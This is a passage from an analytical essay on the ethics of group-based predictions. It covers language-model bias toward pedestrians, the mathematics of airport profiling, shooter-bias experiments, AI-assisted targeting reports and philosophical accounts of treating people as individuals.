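The image results are weaker evidence than the text results, as Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge. Lighting is one possible confounder, because in a dim photograph a model may be more likely to label someone's skin as dark and also less likely to choose to stop, even if skin tone has no effect on the decision. The image models' answers were also inconsistent very often, which would make the models unfit to drive even if they treated all pedestrians equally. In scenes where LLaVA-NeXT answered that the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely, it typically chose to stop only 1% of the time.

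Except for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The team chose this size partly because a car would have trouble running a larger model on board. The models were general-purpose, with no further training for driving, and their input was a single still image or a short text, which contains much less information than a car's sensors collect over several seconds. The scoring also took whichever answer had the higher probability, so a slight shift in probability could change the decision in many scenes at once. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real car would fail to stop.

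FairYield takes its age and disability labels from Andrew Hundt and colleagues, who warned in 2024 that robots driven by language models risk discriminating, acting violently and breaking the law. Martim Brandão worked on both papers. Hundt and other colleagues had argued in 2022 that robots act out harmful stereotypes. The concern therefore extends beyond cars to any robot that uses a general-purpose model to decide how to treat people.

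Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing group cues from the text before the model makes its decision. The model that described the street scenes mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times across 3,346 images, although its instructions did not ask for it. Removing this cue would probably help with Qwen-3, which chose to stop far more often when the text did not mention the pedestrian's sex. It would slightly reduce stopping with Mistral, which stopped less often without that information.

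## Predicting who will attack: airport screening and the use of force

Searching for attackers is a burdening use of a group-based prior, because a passenger whom an airport screener mistakes for an attacker may face a search, an interrogation or a missed flight, whereas an adult whom a car mistakes for a child loses nothing. Attackers are also much rarer than pedestrians who step into the road and, unlike a child at the kerb, can respond to a prediction by changing how they look or whom they send.

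### Nearly everyone a profile picks out is innocent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's airports handle 100 million passengers a year and that 10 of those passengers plan an attack. One group makes up 5% of passengers, and its members are ten times as likely as the average passenger to be attackers. The group contains 5 million passengers, of whom 5 are attackers. Screeners who search the whole group will find half of the attackers by searching 5% of passengers, but they will also search 4,999,995 innocent people, or 999,999 for each attacker they find.

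When the prior is this low, even strong evidence about an individual can leave the probability small. Suppose a scanner sounds an alarm 1,000 times as often for attackers as for other people. After an alarm, the probability that someone is an attacker rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000 for a member of the group, and from 1 in 19 million to about 1 in 19,000 for anyone else. In the invented kerb example, by contrast, a likelihood ratio of only 50 raised a child's probability to 34%.

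Real screening has had the same problem. American airports began screening all passengers in 1973. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, reports that in 1975 screening found 4,783 firearms and, by the government's estimate, stopped about 35 potential hijackers, or one for every 137 firearms. Bringing a gun to an aeroplane is surely better evidence of a planned hijacking than a passenger's ethnicity, but it still pointed to the wrong person more than 99% of the time.

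A search can be reasonable even when the passenger is very unlikely to be an attacker. By the braking rule from the kerb example, a search is justified when the probability that the passenger is an attacker exceeds the harm done by the search divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose an attack would kill 200 people who each had 40 years to live, for a loss of 8,000 years. If a search takes ten minutes, would certainly stop the attack, and each minute of it counts as a minute of lost life, then it is justified for anyone whose probability of being an attacker is above 1 in 420 million. Every passenger in the example is well above that threshold, so the screeners should search everybody, and the group cue makes no difference.

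The cue starts to matter when the measure is more burdensome. If screeners had to hold a passenger for a whole day, the threshold would be about 1 in 2.9 million. Only members of the group exceed it, so under the rule the airport would detain all 5 million of them, nearly all innocent, and let everyone else through, which few people would accept.

### Press's square-root rule

Group cues also become tempting when there are too few screeners to search everyone thoroughly. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that, under certain assumptions, searching people in proportion to their risk is no better than choosing them at random.

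Press assumed a population containing exactly one attacker. The screener knows each person's prior probability of being that attacker, *p*, and repeatedly picks someone at random to inspect, with a probability *q* that can differ from person to person. The screener recognises the attacker on inspection but doesn't remember earlier checks, so the same innocent person may be checked many times. Airports are somewhat like this if the staff at one checkpoint don't know whom the staff at another searched last week.

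If the attacker is someone with selection probability *q*, finding that person takes 1/*q* screenings on average. Nobody knows who the attacker is, so the screener has to average over everyone, weighting each person by the prior:

expected number of screenings = sum of *p* ÷ *q* over the whole population

The selection probabilities must add up to one, so raising one person's chance means lowering somebody else's. The blog post *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* finds the minimum with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for problems with such a constraint, but the reasoning also works in words. A small increase in someone's *q* reduces the expected number of screenings by *p* ÷ *q*² times the increase. If this figure is higher for Anna than for Ben, the screener can save effort by shifting some of Ben's chance to Anna. No such saving remains once *p* ÷ *q*² is the same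 for everyone, which means that *q* must be proportional to the square root of *p*:

*q* = √*p* ÷ sum of √*p* over the whole population

So a traveller who is nine times as likely as another to be the attacker should get three times as many screenings.

Suppose there are 1,000 travellers, and each of the 100 in group A is nine times as likely to be the attacker as each of the other 900. The attacker is then equally likely to be inside or outside the group.

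| Selection rule | Share of screenings that fall on group A | Expected screenings if the attacker is in A | If the attacker is not in A | Overall | Searches of each innocent member of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| In proportion to the prior | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 5 |
| In proportion to its square root | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 | 2 |

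Proportional screening finds an attacker in group A quickly but takes so long to find one outside it that the gain disappears. Whatever the priors are, if *q* equals *p*, each person contributes 1 to the sum, so the total is the size of the population, the same as for random selection. But innocent members of group A go through five searches each instead of one. The square-root rule requires a fifth fewer screenings, though it still searches these people twice as often as random selection does.

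*Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (2021), which is about software that searches for computer programs and not about security, proves that square-root sampling is optimal among all methods that don't remember their previous draws. Whether this result should guide policy depends on how well its assumptions fit airport screening.

### Memory, weak tests and one-way trips

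The number of checks needed depends heavily on whether the screener can remember who has been checked. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, compared 16 versions of the problem. A screener who can list everyone and check each person once should check them in descending order of prior. With the 1,000 travellers, this takes about 300 checks on average. Checking the same list in random order, without a profile, takes about 500, while a screener who uses the best profile but keeps no record needs 800. In this example, keeping a record of who has passed a check saves more checks than knowing who is in group A, and it spares innocent people from repeated searches.

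Hoogstrate and Klaassen also considered inspections that sometimes miss the attacker. If people can't be listed in order, the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of *p* ÷ *s*, where *s* is the chance that an inspection recognises the attacker. If the equipment works only a quarter as well on one group, members of that group should be searched twice as often as other people with the same *p*. People whom the equipment reads badly therefore bear more of the burden at an airport, whereas on the road, a wheelchair user whose movements the software couldn't read got less protection than other people.

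Frequent flyers should face a lower chance of a search on each trip because they pass the checkpoint more often. Someone who flies ten times as often as another passenger with the same prior should be a tenth as likely to be searched on each trip. A screener who considered only each passenger's risk would search frequent flyers far too often.

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, made a more basic objection in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012). Press minimised the time it takes to find the attacker, which assumes that the attacker keeps coming back, but a suicide bomber who gets past the checkpoint won't return. Meng therefore argued that screeners should minimise the chance that the attacker escapes on a single pass. The best way to do that is to search the people with the highest priors until the staff run out of time.

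Meng's example has 880 passengers, of whom the staff can search 220. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the attacker, 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and the other 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. If everyone is equally likely to be searched, the attacker gets through 75% of the time. The square-root rule reduces this to 33.75%, and searching the 220 highest-risk passengers reduces it to 15%.

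The advantage shrinks if the attacker has to pass many times. Meng proved that as the number of passes grows, the best policy for preventing escape approaches searching everyone with equal probability. In his example, equal probabilities work better than the square-root rule from the fifteenth pass, because the square-root rule searches low-risk passengers only one time in eight. This might be relevant to a courier who crosses a border every week, but it is hardly relevant to a bomber, who may need to pass only once.

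Meng seems right about the goal of airport screening. Where an attacker needs to get through only once, the inefficiency of strong profiling can't justify abandoning profiling, though Press told Scientific American, in *Face Value*, that it "could actually lead one to a decision not to profile at all". Meng didn't endorse strong profiling either. He warned that the real problem is far more complex than either model, partly because attackers can exploit any policy that treats people unequally.

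His example also gives the screener an unusually good profile, since 240 of the 880 passengers account for 90% of the risk. Suppose staff in the country with 100 million passengers and 10 attackers can search 1 million people. Random searches would catch one attacker in a hundred on average. Searching only members of the high-risk group would catch one in ten, but the other nine would still get through.

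### Recruits from outside the profile

If an airport searches only the highest-risk passengers, everyone else can board without a search. An organisation that works out the profile can then send someone who doesn't fit it.

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, based his case against profiling young Muslim men on how people might respond to it. He accepted that searching a higher-risk group more often must catch more attackers at first, but argued that both groups would respond over time. Fewer members of the profiled group will attempt an attack because they have more reason to expect capture, while more people outside the profile may attempt one because they are searched less. Economists call the strength of such a response *elasticity*. If the people outside the profile respond more strongly, profiling can increase the total number of attacks. In one of Harcourt's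 illustrations, the average rate rises from 1.15 to 1.3 per 100 million people after the police begin to profile.

He saw no reason to assume that the two groups respond equally. If religious conviction, for example, makes members of one group more willing to attack, it may also make them harder to deter.

Harcourt's examples show that attackers adapt, but not that profiling backfires. According to an expert he quotes, suicide bombers in Israel were at first religious young men, but from 2002 they also included secular Palestinians, women and teenage girls. Some bombers shaved their beards or wore Israeli uniforms. But the organisations that recruited them may have had other reasons to accept women, such as a larger supply of volunteers. Harcourt also cites research on the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. Hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of attack, such as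 assassinations and hostage-taking, rose by proportionally more. This is evidence that attackers switch methods, but it doesn't show how readily they switch recruits, because the detectors screened everyone.

A group that has to recruit outside its usual circles may find fewer volunteers, or less reliable ones, and Harcourt acknowledges that substitution could lead to less harmful attacks. He found no study that measured these effects for profiling. A 2006 review of more than 20,000 studies of terrorism had found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations of counter-terrorism programmes, and a leading Israeli researcher told Harcourt that he knew of no empirical research on the efficiency of profiling in Israel. Harcourt concluded that there was no good reason to give up anyone's right to equal treatment for a benefit that nobody had shown to exist. His argument is stronger than an ordinary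 appeal to uncertainty because, on his account, profiling might cause deaths.

Even the group's higher risk is hard to measure. Harcourt compared the attackers of 1993 and 2001 with census figures and estimated that young men of Arab descent in the United States were at least 100 times as likely as other people to commit such attacks. But the 19 hijackers of 2001 had come from abroad, so dividing their number by a count of American residents is a poor measure of the risk from a resident. They also acted together, which makes them closer to one observation than to 19. Press, Meng, and Hoogstrate and Klaassen all assume that the screener knows the priors, but with so few attackers nobody could estimate them well.

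### Risse and Zeckhauser's defence

Risse and Zeckhauser's *Racial Profiling* (2004), the best-known philosophical defence of profiling, appeared two years before Harcourt's paper and already allowed for part of his objection. Risse and Zeckhauser assume that members of some racial groups are more likely to commit certain crimes, and that police can reduce crime by stopping or searching them more often than others. They write that if either assumption is false, the moral question doesn't arise. They argue that police should search people from every group, but at different rates, because if police searched only the group most likely to offend, everyone else would get a "free crime" and terrorists would recruit from the other groups.

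This answers the simplest version of the recruitment problem, but not Harcourt's, in which shifting searches even moderately could increase attacks. Risse and Zeckhauser assume that profiling reduces crime, so the two papers disagree more about whether that assumption is justified than about ethics.

Risse and Zeckhauser's more original argument is a reply to the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who held that profiling fails even a utilitarian test once one counts the resentment, hurt and loss of trust it causes among minorities. They reply that most of this harm comes from the racism of the surrounding society. They call such harm *expressive*, meaning that an act hurts mainly because of its connection to other practices. They think a utilitarian should count only the harm that profiling adds, and that the gain in security often outweighs it.

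They support this with two thought experiments. They conjecture that in a society without racism, nobody would be offended if police used race in an investigation, and that if the United States banned profiling tomorrow but otherwise stayed the same, minorities would feel almost as much resentment as before.

Only the thought experiment about a ban bears on how much harm profiling adds in a society where racism exists. Even if profiling hurts people because of that racism, anyone deciding whether to profile should still count the harm. How much a ban would reduce resentment is an empirical question, and Risse and Zeckhauser give no data on it. The answer probably depends on how often the same people are searched. They mention a Black dentist in New Jersey whom state troopers stopped more than fifty times in under ten years without ever giving him a ticket. They call the case extreme and treat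 police abuse as a separate problem, but Press's model also predicts repeated stops of the same innocent people when police search in proportion to risk and keep no record of past searches.

Risse and Zeckhauser's argument is mostly about highway and street searches, where offenders are much more common than at airports. In one of their examples, 10% of a group breaks the law, compared with 5% of the population, so searching the group doubles the number of offenders caught per search. That means searching nine innocent people for each offender. In the invented airport, the figure was nearly a million. They suggest that a justification for highway searches would apply even more strongly to airports, where the threat is more immediate and passengers expect a check. That may be true of a bag search, but the tiny chance of finding an attacker makes it harder to justify anything much more burdensome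 for the passenger.

### Whether profiling found more offenders

The clearest American test began in 2002, after the attacks of the previous year, when the government started requiring men from a list of Arab and Muslim countries to register and give their fingerprints. Tens of thousands did so. The government suspended the programme in 2011. The American Civil Liberties Union said at the time that it had not led to a single terrorism-related conviction, according to *Racial Profiling*, a page from the Costs of War research project at Brown University.

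That result doesn't show that the registered men posed no more risk than anyone else. If each had a 1-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, like the high-risk group in the airport example, there would be only about a 5% chance that a register of 50,000 men included one. The programme would probably have found no attackers even if the belief behind it had been correct, which is a good reason not to have run it. The convictions also can't show whether registration deterred anyone.

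Police searches for drugs and weapons provide more data because offenders are more common. Risse and Zeckhauser cite a 2003 *Boston Globe* report that Massachusetts police were far more likely to search the cars of Black and Hispanic drivers they had stopped, but that White drivers were more likely to face drug charges after a search. They add that if White drivers really did carry drugs more often, an effective profile would have to target them.

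*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* found that officers in New York barely took risk into account when deciding whom to frisk, and frisked even the lowest-risk people they stopped more than 40% of the time. If they had predicted more accurately who was carrying a weapon and frisked only people likely to have one, they could have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, and in particular far fewer people from minorities.

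Better observation of behaviour may help as well. Officers in the City of London's Project Servator are trained to spot suspicious behaviour. *A comparison of Project Servator and routine stop and search outcomes* compared 175 searches by Servator officers with 1,098 routine searches, all based on behaviour alone. The odds that a search led to a positive outcome were 3.7 times as high for Servator. White people made up 66% of those searched by Servator officers and 54% of those searched routinely. The study did not assign officers or places at random, and it did not test ethnic profiling, but its results suggest that officers who are good at reading individual evidence can find more offenders without searching more people from minorities. The section on testing returns to the difficulty of comparing search success between groups.

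### A second to decide whether to shoot

An airport screener can ask a passenger to wait, but a police officer facing someone who may be holding a gun often has about a second to decide. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, studied such decisions with a video game. Young men, half of them Black and half White, appeared against backgrounds such as parks and city streets. Some held guns and others held harmless objects such as phones. Players had to "shoot" the armed men and press a different button for the rest.

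White players were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide against shooting an unarmed man if he was White. When players had less time, the difference showed up in their mistakes instead of their speed. In further experiments, Black and White players showed similar levels of bias. The size of the bias varied with how strongly players thought American culture associates Black people with danger, but it did not vary with players' own prejudice.

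A prior affects a judgment more when there is less time to look, as with a pedestrian who has just come into view. But in the game a Black man was no more likely than a White man to be armed, so the race-based expectation that players brought from outside it could only lead to mistakes.

Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of this kind in a 2015 meta-analysis. Players were faster to shoot armed Black targets than armed White ones, slower to hold fire on unarmed Black targets, and generally needed less evidence before shooting a Black target. The differences were small, between about a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. Pressing a button at a still image is also very different from an armed encounter, so the size of the laboratory effect is weak evidence about real shootings. Experiments with police officers suggest that training may improve the final decision whether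 to shoot without removing the difference in speed.

A small bias matters more in decisions to use force than it would in a braking system, where expecting the worst of someone causes a delay of a few seconds. The most useful remedy may be to give officers more time, for example by having them keep their distance or take cover.

### The Baltimore gun alert

Automated gun detectors can set off the hurried encounters in which people make mistakes, even though they are meant to provide better evidence. In October 2025, a detector made by Omnilert raised an alert about a 16-year-old pupil who had been holding a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, and found no gun. BBC News and other outlets reported that the school district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but that the principal didn't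 know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support.

The boy is Black, and his race may have played a part. One false alert is not enough to determine whether the software would have responded differently to a White pupil holding the same packet in the same way. That would require a paired test. It is also unclear from the reports whether the police would have treated another pupil differently.

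The police acted on the alert even though people had looked at the image and correctly judged that there was no gun, which was a failure to use individual evidence. Guns are rare enough at schools that even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms, as the scanner did in the airport example. If a team of armed officers responds to each alarm, the review matters at least as much as the detector's accuracy.

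### Men as presumed combatants

In war, a prediction that someone is an enemy fighter can be a reason to kill that person. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. Some of them said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If the system had marked a woman, the officers assumed it was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

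The army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

If the officers' account is accurate, they used sex as a group cue, which works much better for ruling people out than for identifying fighters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area has equal numbers of adult men and women, and that 5% of the men and none of the women are fighters. An adult picked at random then has a 2.5% chance of being a fighter. Learning that the adult is a woman reduces that chance to zero, but learning that the adult is a man only doubles it to 5%, so 19 men in 20 are still civilians. Checking the target's sex would therefore catch the system's mistakes when it had picked a woman, but not when it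 had wrongly picked a man. If the system mostly picked men to begin with, the check would catch very few of its mistakes.

The same presumption has affected how governments count the dead. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a drone strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. This did not involve AI, but records made this way would appear to confirm that men near a target are fighters, whether or not they were. Engineers who trained a targeting system on those records would build the presumption into its predictions.

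## Whether an accurate generalisation wrongs the person it is applied to

In the summer of 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner for friends at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the day before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As he walked through the club, a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin, who was Black and wearing a suit, replied that she could try one of the attendants, who were all in uniform.

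Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, points out that the woman's generalisation was accurate. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black, so a Black man in the lobby was very likely to be an attendant. Franklin still seems to have had a complaint, even though the woman's expectation was true, unlike that of the players in the shooting game, which was false within the game.

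Gendler presents a dilemma for someone who rejects racism. They can ignore base rates and reason badly, or take them in and end up treating people differently by race. For an example of the first problem, suppose a pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. The chance that it was Cambodian is only 41%, but someone who ignored the base rate would put it at 80%. Gendler calls it "the sad conclusion" that, in a society structured by race, it seems "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

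Many people ignore base rates that correlate with race. Gendler describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which participants judged insurers that charged more in riskier neighbourhoods. Most participants accepted the practice at first, but many of them, especially liberals, rejected it when they learned that the risk correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up.

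Gendler also argues that knowing the base rates mentally drains people, because they have to suppress associations they reject. Her evidence includes studies in which White students did worse on a test of self-control after talking to a Black experimenter. Psychologists have since had trouble replicating this kind of mental depletion. Lassiter and Ballantyne also reply in *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) that people can arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers the associations. Machines don't get mentally tired, so only the moral half of the dilemma matters for them.

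The woman's reasoning was also worse than it first appears, because she used the group-based prior correctly but ignored the individual evidence of Franklin's suit. Suppose that the lobby held 50 Black attendants for every Black member, so that a Black man there had a 98% chance of being an attendant. If only 1 attendant in 500 was ever out of uniform and every member wore a suit, the suit would lower that chance to about 9%. If the club had instead dressed its attendants in the same suits as its members, she would have been right 98% of the time, but Franklin would hardly have been less insulted. Philosophers disagree about whether she would have wronged him in that case.

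### Schauer's defence of generalising

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalising in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Nobody can know everything about a stranger, so every decision about one relies on what is usually true of similar people. Even evidence that looks personal depends on generalisations. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of hearing someone call another person "sweetie" and concluding that they are a couple, which is a good inference only because people mostly keep such words for their partners. Schauer called apparently individual analysis "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". He argued that generalising can't be wrong in itself if nobody can avoid it, so a critic has to show that a particular generalisation is false or that a better one was readily available.

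Judging a stranger by apparent group membership is sometimes plainly innocent. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, imagines a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket and approaches someone in uniform, expecting them to be an employee who will help.

But the fact that nobody can avoid generalising doesn't show that accurate generalisations never wrong anyone. Nobody can avoid touching other people on a crowded train, yet some touching on trains is still wrong. Schauer could reply that critics must now explain what makes the wrongful cases wrong. He offered a partial explanation himself. People tend to give race more weight than it deserves, so there is reason to make them give it less than the statistics alone would support. This is a good argument about police officers, but it is weaker when applied to a machine whose weights engineers can measure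 and correct. It also would not help Franklin, because in the version with identical suits the woman gave his race no more weight than it deserved.

### The right to be treated as an individual

Franklin might have said that the woman failed to treat him as an individual. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), tries to say what this complaint means. His argument runs roughly as follows:

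1. People are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous: they make choices, and over time those choices partly make them who they are.
2. Respecting someone as autonomous requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices, where it is relevant and reasonably available.
3. Someone who judges a person by race alone, when such evidence is to hand, fails to do this.
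4. So that judgement disrespects the person, even if it is statistically sound.

Eidelson compares failing to treat someone as an individual to judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials. A licensing board can fail in the same way, even if race plays no part, when it rejects an applicant for an old conviction despite clear evidence that he has rebuilt his life. Eidelson adds that a prediction about someone's choices must leave room for the person to choose otherwise.

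He explains at length that his account allows group-based priors. In his view, respecting a person requires considering more information about them, which can include their race or sex. A car meets his condition if it weighs a child's age along with the child's movements, but not if it stops watching once it has classified the child.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish political philosopher, doubts that evidence of a person's choices is special. An applicant's clean record since prison predicts good conduct only because most people with such records stay out of trouble, which is also a fact about a group. He therefore defines treating people as individuals, in a passage Beeghly quotes, as using all the relevant information reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". By this standard, the real woman at the Cosmos Club failed to treat the man as an individual because she ignored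 his suit, but she would have done nothing wrong if attendants and members had dressed alike.

Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about disrespect into a general demand to be careful with evidence. Beeghly makes a sharper objection by imagining a man on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and believes the protesters are paedophiles. He grew up in a closed sect and has never had access to information that would correct him. He has used all the information available to him, so by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition he has treated the protesters as individuals, though he has surely wronged them if beliefs can wrong anyone.

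Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, also find a gap in Eidelson's account. Locking someone up without cause violates their autonomy, but the prisoner wouldn't naturally complain of not being treated as an individual. They propose that treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents with their own intentions. Men as a group have no intentions, so a judgement based only on a man's sex fails to consider his. But some groups do act together, and it can then be a mistake to consider their members only as individuals. If a teacher is leading a line of pupils across a road, a car that predicts each pupil separately misses the plan they share.

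On the road, following any of these accounts means doing nearly the same thing, which is to keep looking for evidence about the individual. The accounts disagree about someone who has just come into view and whose choices have not yet provided any evidence. In that case, Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen both allow the use of the group-based prior, but neither can explain why Franklin would still have had a complaint if everyone in the lobby had worn the same suit.

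### Moral encroachment

*Moral encroachment* is the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) give the example of a medical program, which should require more and better tests before diagnosing prostate cancer from a 75% chance than before diagnosing flu from a 75% chance. If mistaken beliefs about race are also harmful, odds that would justify a harmless belief may be too low to justify a belief about race. This would dissolve Gendler's dilemma, because the woman's belief would not be rational.

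Bolinger explains that the stakes are high even when each mistake is small, because the same group always bears the risk of being misjudged. In the club with identical suits, a guest who assumes every Black man is an attendant is right 98% of the time, but she is wrong about every Black member, and each of those members will meet many such guests.

In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Rima Basu argues that someone who holds a racist belief risks error and also overlooks a distinct wrong done to the person the belief is about. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that one should often keep in mind that the person being judged may be an exception to the statistics.

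In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner considers the belief that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant, held because most women there are. The evidence supports this belief, and the word "probably" already allows for exceptions, so it is hard to see how higher stakes could make it unreasonable. Gardiner thinks we can explain what is morally wrong with such beliefs by looking at the wider understanding of the world they belong to, without changing the standards of evidence. The fault may instead lie in the prejudice that produced the belief. Brinkerhoff (2025) examines this claim in the case of sexism in *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World*.

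Defenders of encroachment can reply that people rarely stop at believing that something is probably true. The woman took it as settled that Franklin worked there and gave him an order without asking.

The dispute matters less in a well-designed car, because the braking threshold already accounts for the moral stakes. An engineer who also adjusted the probability for those stakes would count the same harm twice. Johnson King and Babic propose a similar solution for people in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*. They argue that a rational person may take into account how bad each kind of error would be, and they present this as "good news" after Gendler's sad conclusion.

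High stakes can also make a belief easier to justify. Cassell (2024), in *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling*, discusses racial generalisations that have this effect. For example, if doctors too often ignore Black patients' pain, that is a reason to be readier to believe a Black patient who reports it. Slowing for a child is similar, since the car should need very little evidence to act on the expectation that a child might run.

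### Demeaning treatment

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues from the equal moral worth of all people that treating them differently wrongs them when it demeans them. To demean someone is to have power over them and treat them as worth less. Whether an act demeans depends on its setting, including how society has treated people with the same trait in the past, but not on the motive or on whether the generalisation behind the act is accurate.

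Seating pupils by race demeans them even if all the seats are equally good, while seating them by surname does not. This difference explains the Cosmos Club case with identical suits better than the accounts based on evidence do. In a country where White people had long treated Black people as servants, ordering a Black man to fetch a coat put him back in that role, however likely he was to be an attendant.

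One difficulty for Hellman's account is that people disagree about what demeans, and another is that discrimination can be invisible. If cars copied the skin-tone gap found in how Austin drivers treat pedestrians, no pedestrian could see an insult in any single car driving past, yet the pattern would seem wrong. Hellman answers that an act's meaning does not depend on whether anybody notices it, and that people can argue about the best interpretation of an act as they argue about other moral questions. This answer works for the woman with the coat check, but it seems strained for a statistical difference that emerges only over thousands of crossings, where it is simpler to object to the delay and the danger.

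Eidelson distinguishes two kinds of disrespect that Hellman's critics sometimes confuse. Some acts, such as raising a middle finger, are disrespectful only because of a convention, while others, such as ignoring what a person has made of himself, would be disrespectful under any convention. Risse and Zeckhauser claim that profiling hurts mainly because of the surrounding racism. The harm they describe also depends on its social setting, though they would give it less weight than Hellman would.

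### Harm and compounded injustice

Lippert-Rasmussen's own explanation of wrongful discrimination is simpler than any of these. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, his book argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong "first and foremost because of its harmful effects". On this view, an accurate generalisation wrongs people if using it leaves them worse off without a sufficient gain to justify that, and accuracy matters only because mistakes tend to do harm.

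The standard objection to harm-based accounts of discrimination is a case in which the victim is not harmed. Suppose an employer rejects a Black applicant out of contempt, and the applicant gets a better job the next day. He still seems to have a complaint, although the rejection benefited him. A defender of the harm-based account can answer that contemptuous hiring harms people in general, but then the applicant's complaint depends on what happens to others.

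Hellman later added a duty not to *compound injustice*. Her example is an insurer that charges women more if their partners have beaten them. The insurer may be right that these women are more likely to be injured again, but it uses the effect of an earlier wrong as a reason to make the victim worse off. Even if the insurer has no contempt for her and played no part in the abuse, it has a reason not to add to the injustice.

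Read strictly, this duty could rule out a lot, because past injustice has shaped many of the differences between groups. But in the earlier example of a city with too few crossings where Black residents live, a car that ignored where people cross would put those residents in more danger. A defender of the duty can reply that it applies to decisions that make victims worse off, such as an insurer charging them a higher premium. A car that slows on streets without crossings doesn't compound the injustice, and may even reduce it slightly.

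Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, suggests that the right to be treated as an individual is an entitlement to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. (She is the same philosopher as Bolinger, under a later name.) On this view, a screener may use statistics as long as the same innocent people don't repeatedly bear the burden of keeping everyone else safe. The account seems to me too abstract to settle how large a share is fair, but it does explain why detaining 5 million passengers to catch five attackers is troubling even if the profile is accurate.

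### The gatecrashers

Courts are wary of statistical evidence too. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats but only 499 paid admissions, so 501 spectators got in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator at random. No tickets were issued, and nobody saw how he got in. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone thinks the spectator should win. Raising the number of gatecrashers to 990 makes the chance 99% but hardly changes that judgement, even though many courts would accept an eyewitness who is right only 90% of the time.

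Judith Jarvis Thomson explained this in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) by arguing that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what this man did. If he climbed the fence and a witness saw him, his climbing caused the testimony. The headcount has no such connection to him, so even a correct verdict would be luck, because the court would have found against a neighbour who had paid on the same evidence. Philosophie.ch (2022) discusses a related explanation, that a belief is rational only if the evidence rules out every relevant way it could be wrong.

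Schauer's point applies here too, since a court trusts the witness only because similar witnesses are usually right. But if the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, whereas the headcount would have been almost the same.

When a pedestrian at the kerb turns their shoulders, the movement passes this test, because someone who did not mean to cross would probably not have turned. The fact that a pedestrian is a child fails it, because they would be a child whether or not they meant to cross. If Thomson's demand applied to braking, a car could not slow for a child until the child moved. Few people would accept that, because braking doesn't find the child guilty of anything.

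Pundik's argument against predictive evidence in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* is limited to punishment. He argues that criminal law can justify excluding such evidence if it assumes that free actions have no probabilities, since punishment depends on culpability, which depends on free choice. A self-driving car could not use that assumption, because it would then have no way to estimate whether anyone will step into the road.

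Some preventive measures also require individualised evidence, though. If a doctor learned that 501 of the 1,000 spectators had eaten contaminated food, she could offer all of them a harmless tablet without testing anyone. If the authorities wanted to lock all 1,000 in for a month to stop an infection, the spectators would reasonably insist on tests. The more a measure burdens a person, the stronger the case for individualised evidence, even when nobody is blaming them.

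### A child and a man at the kerb

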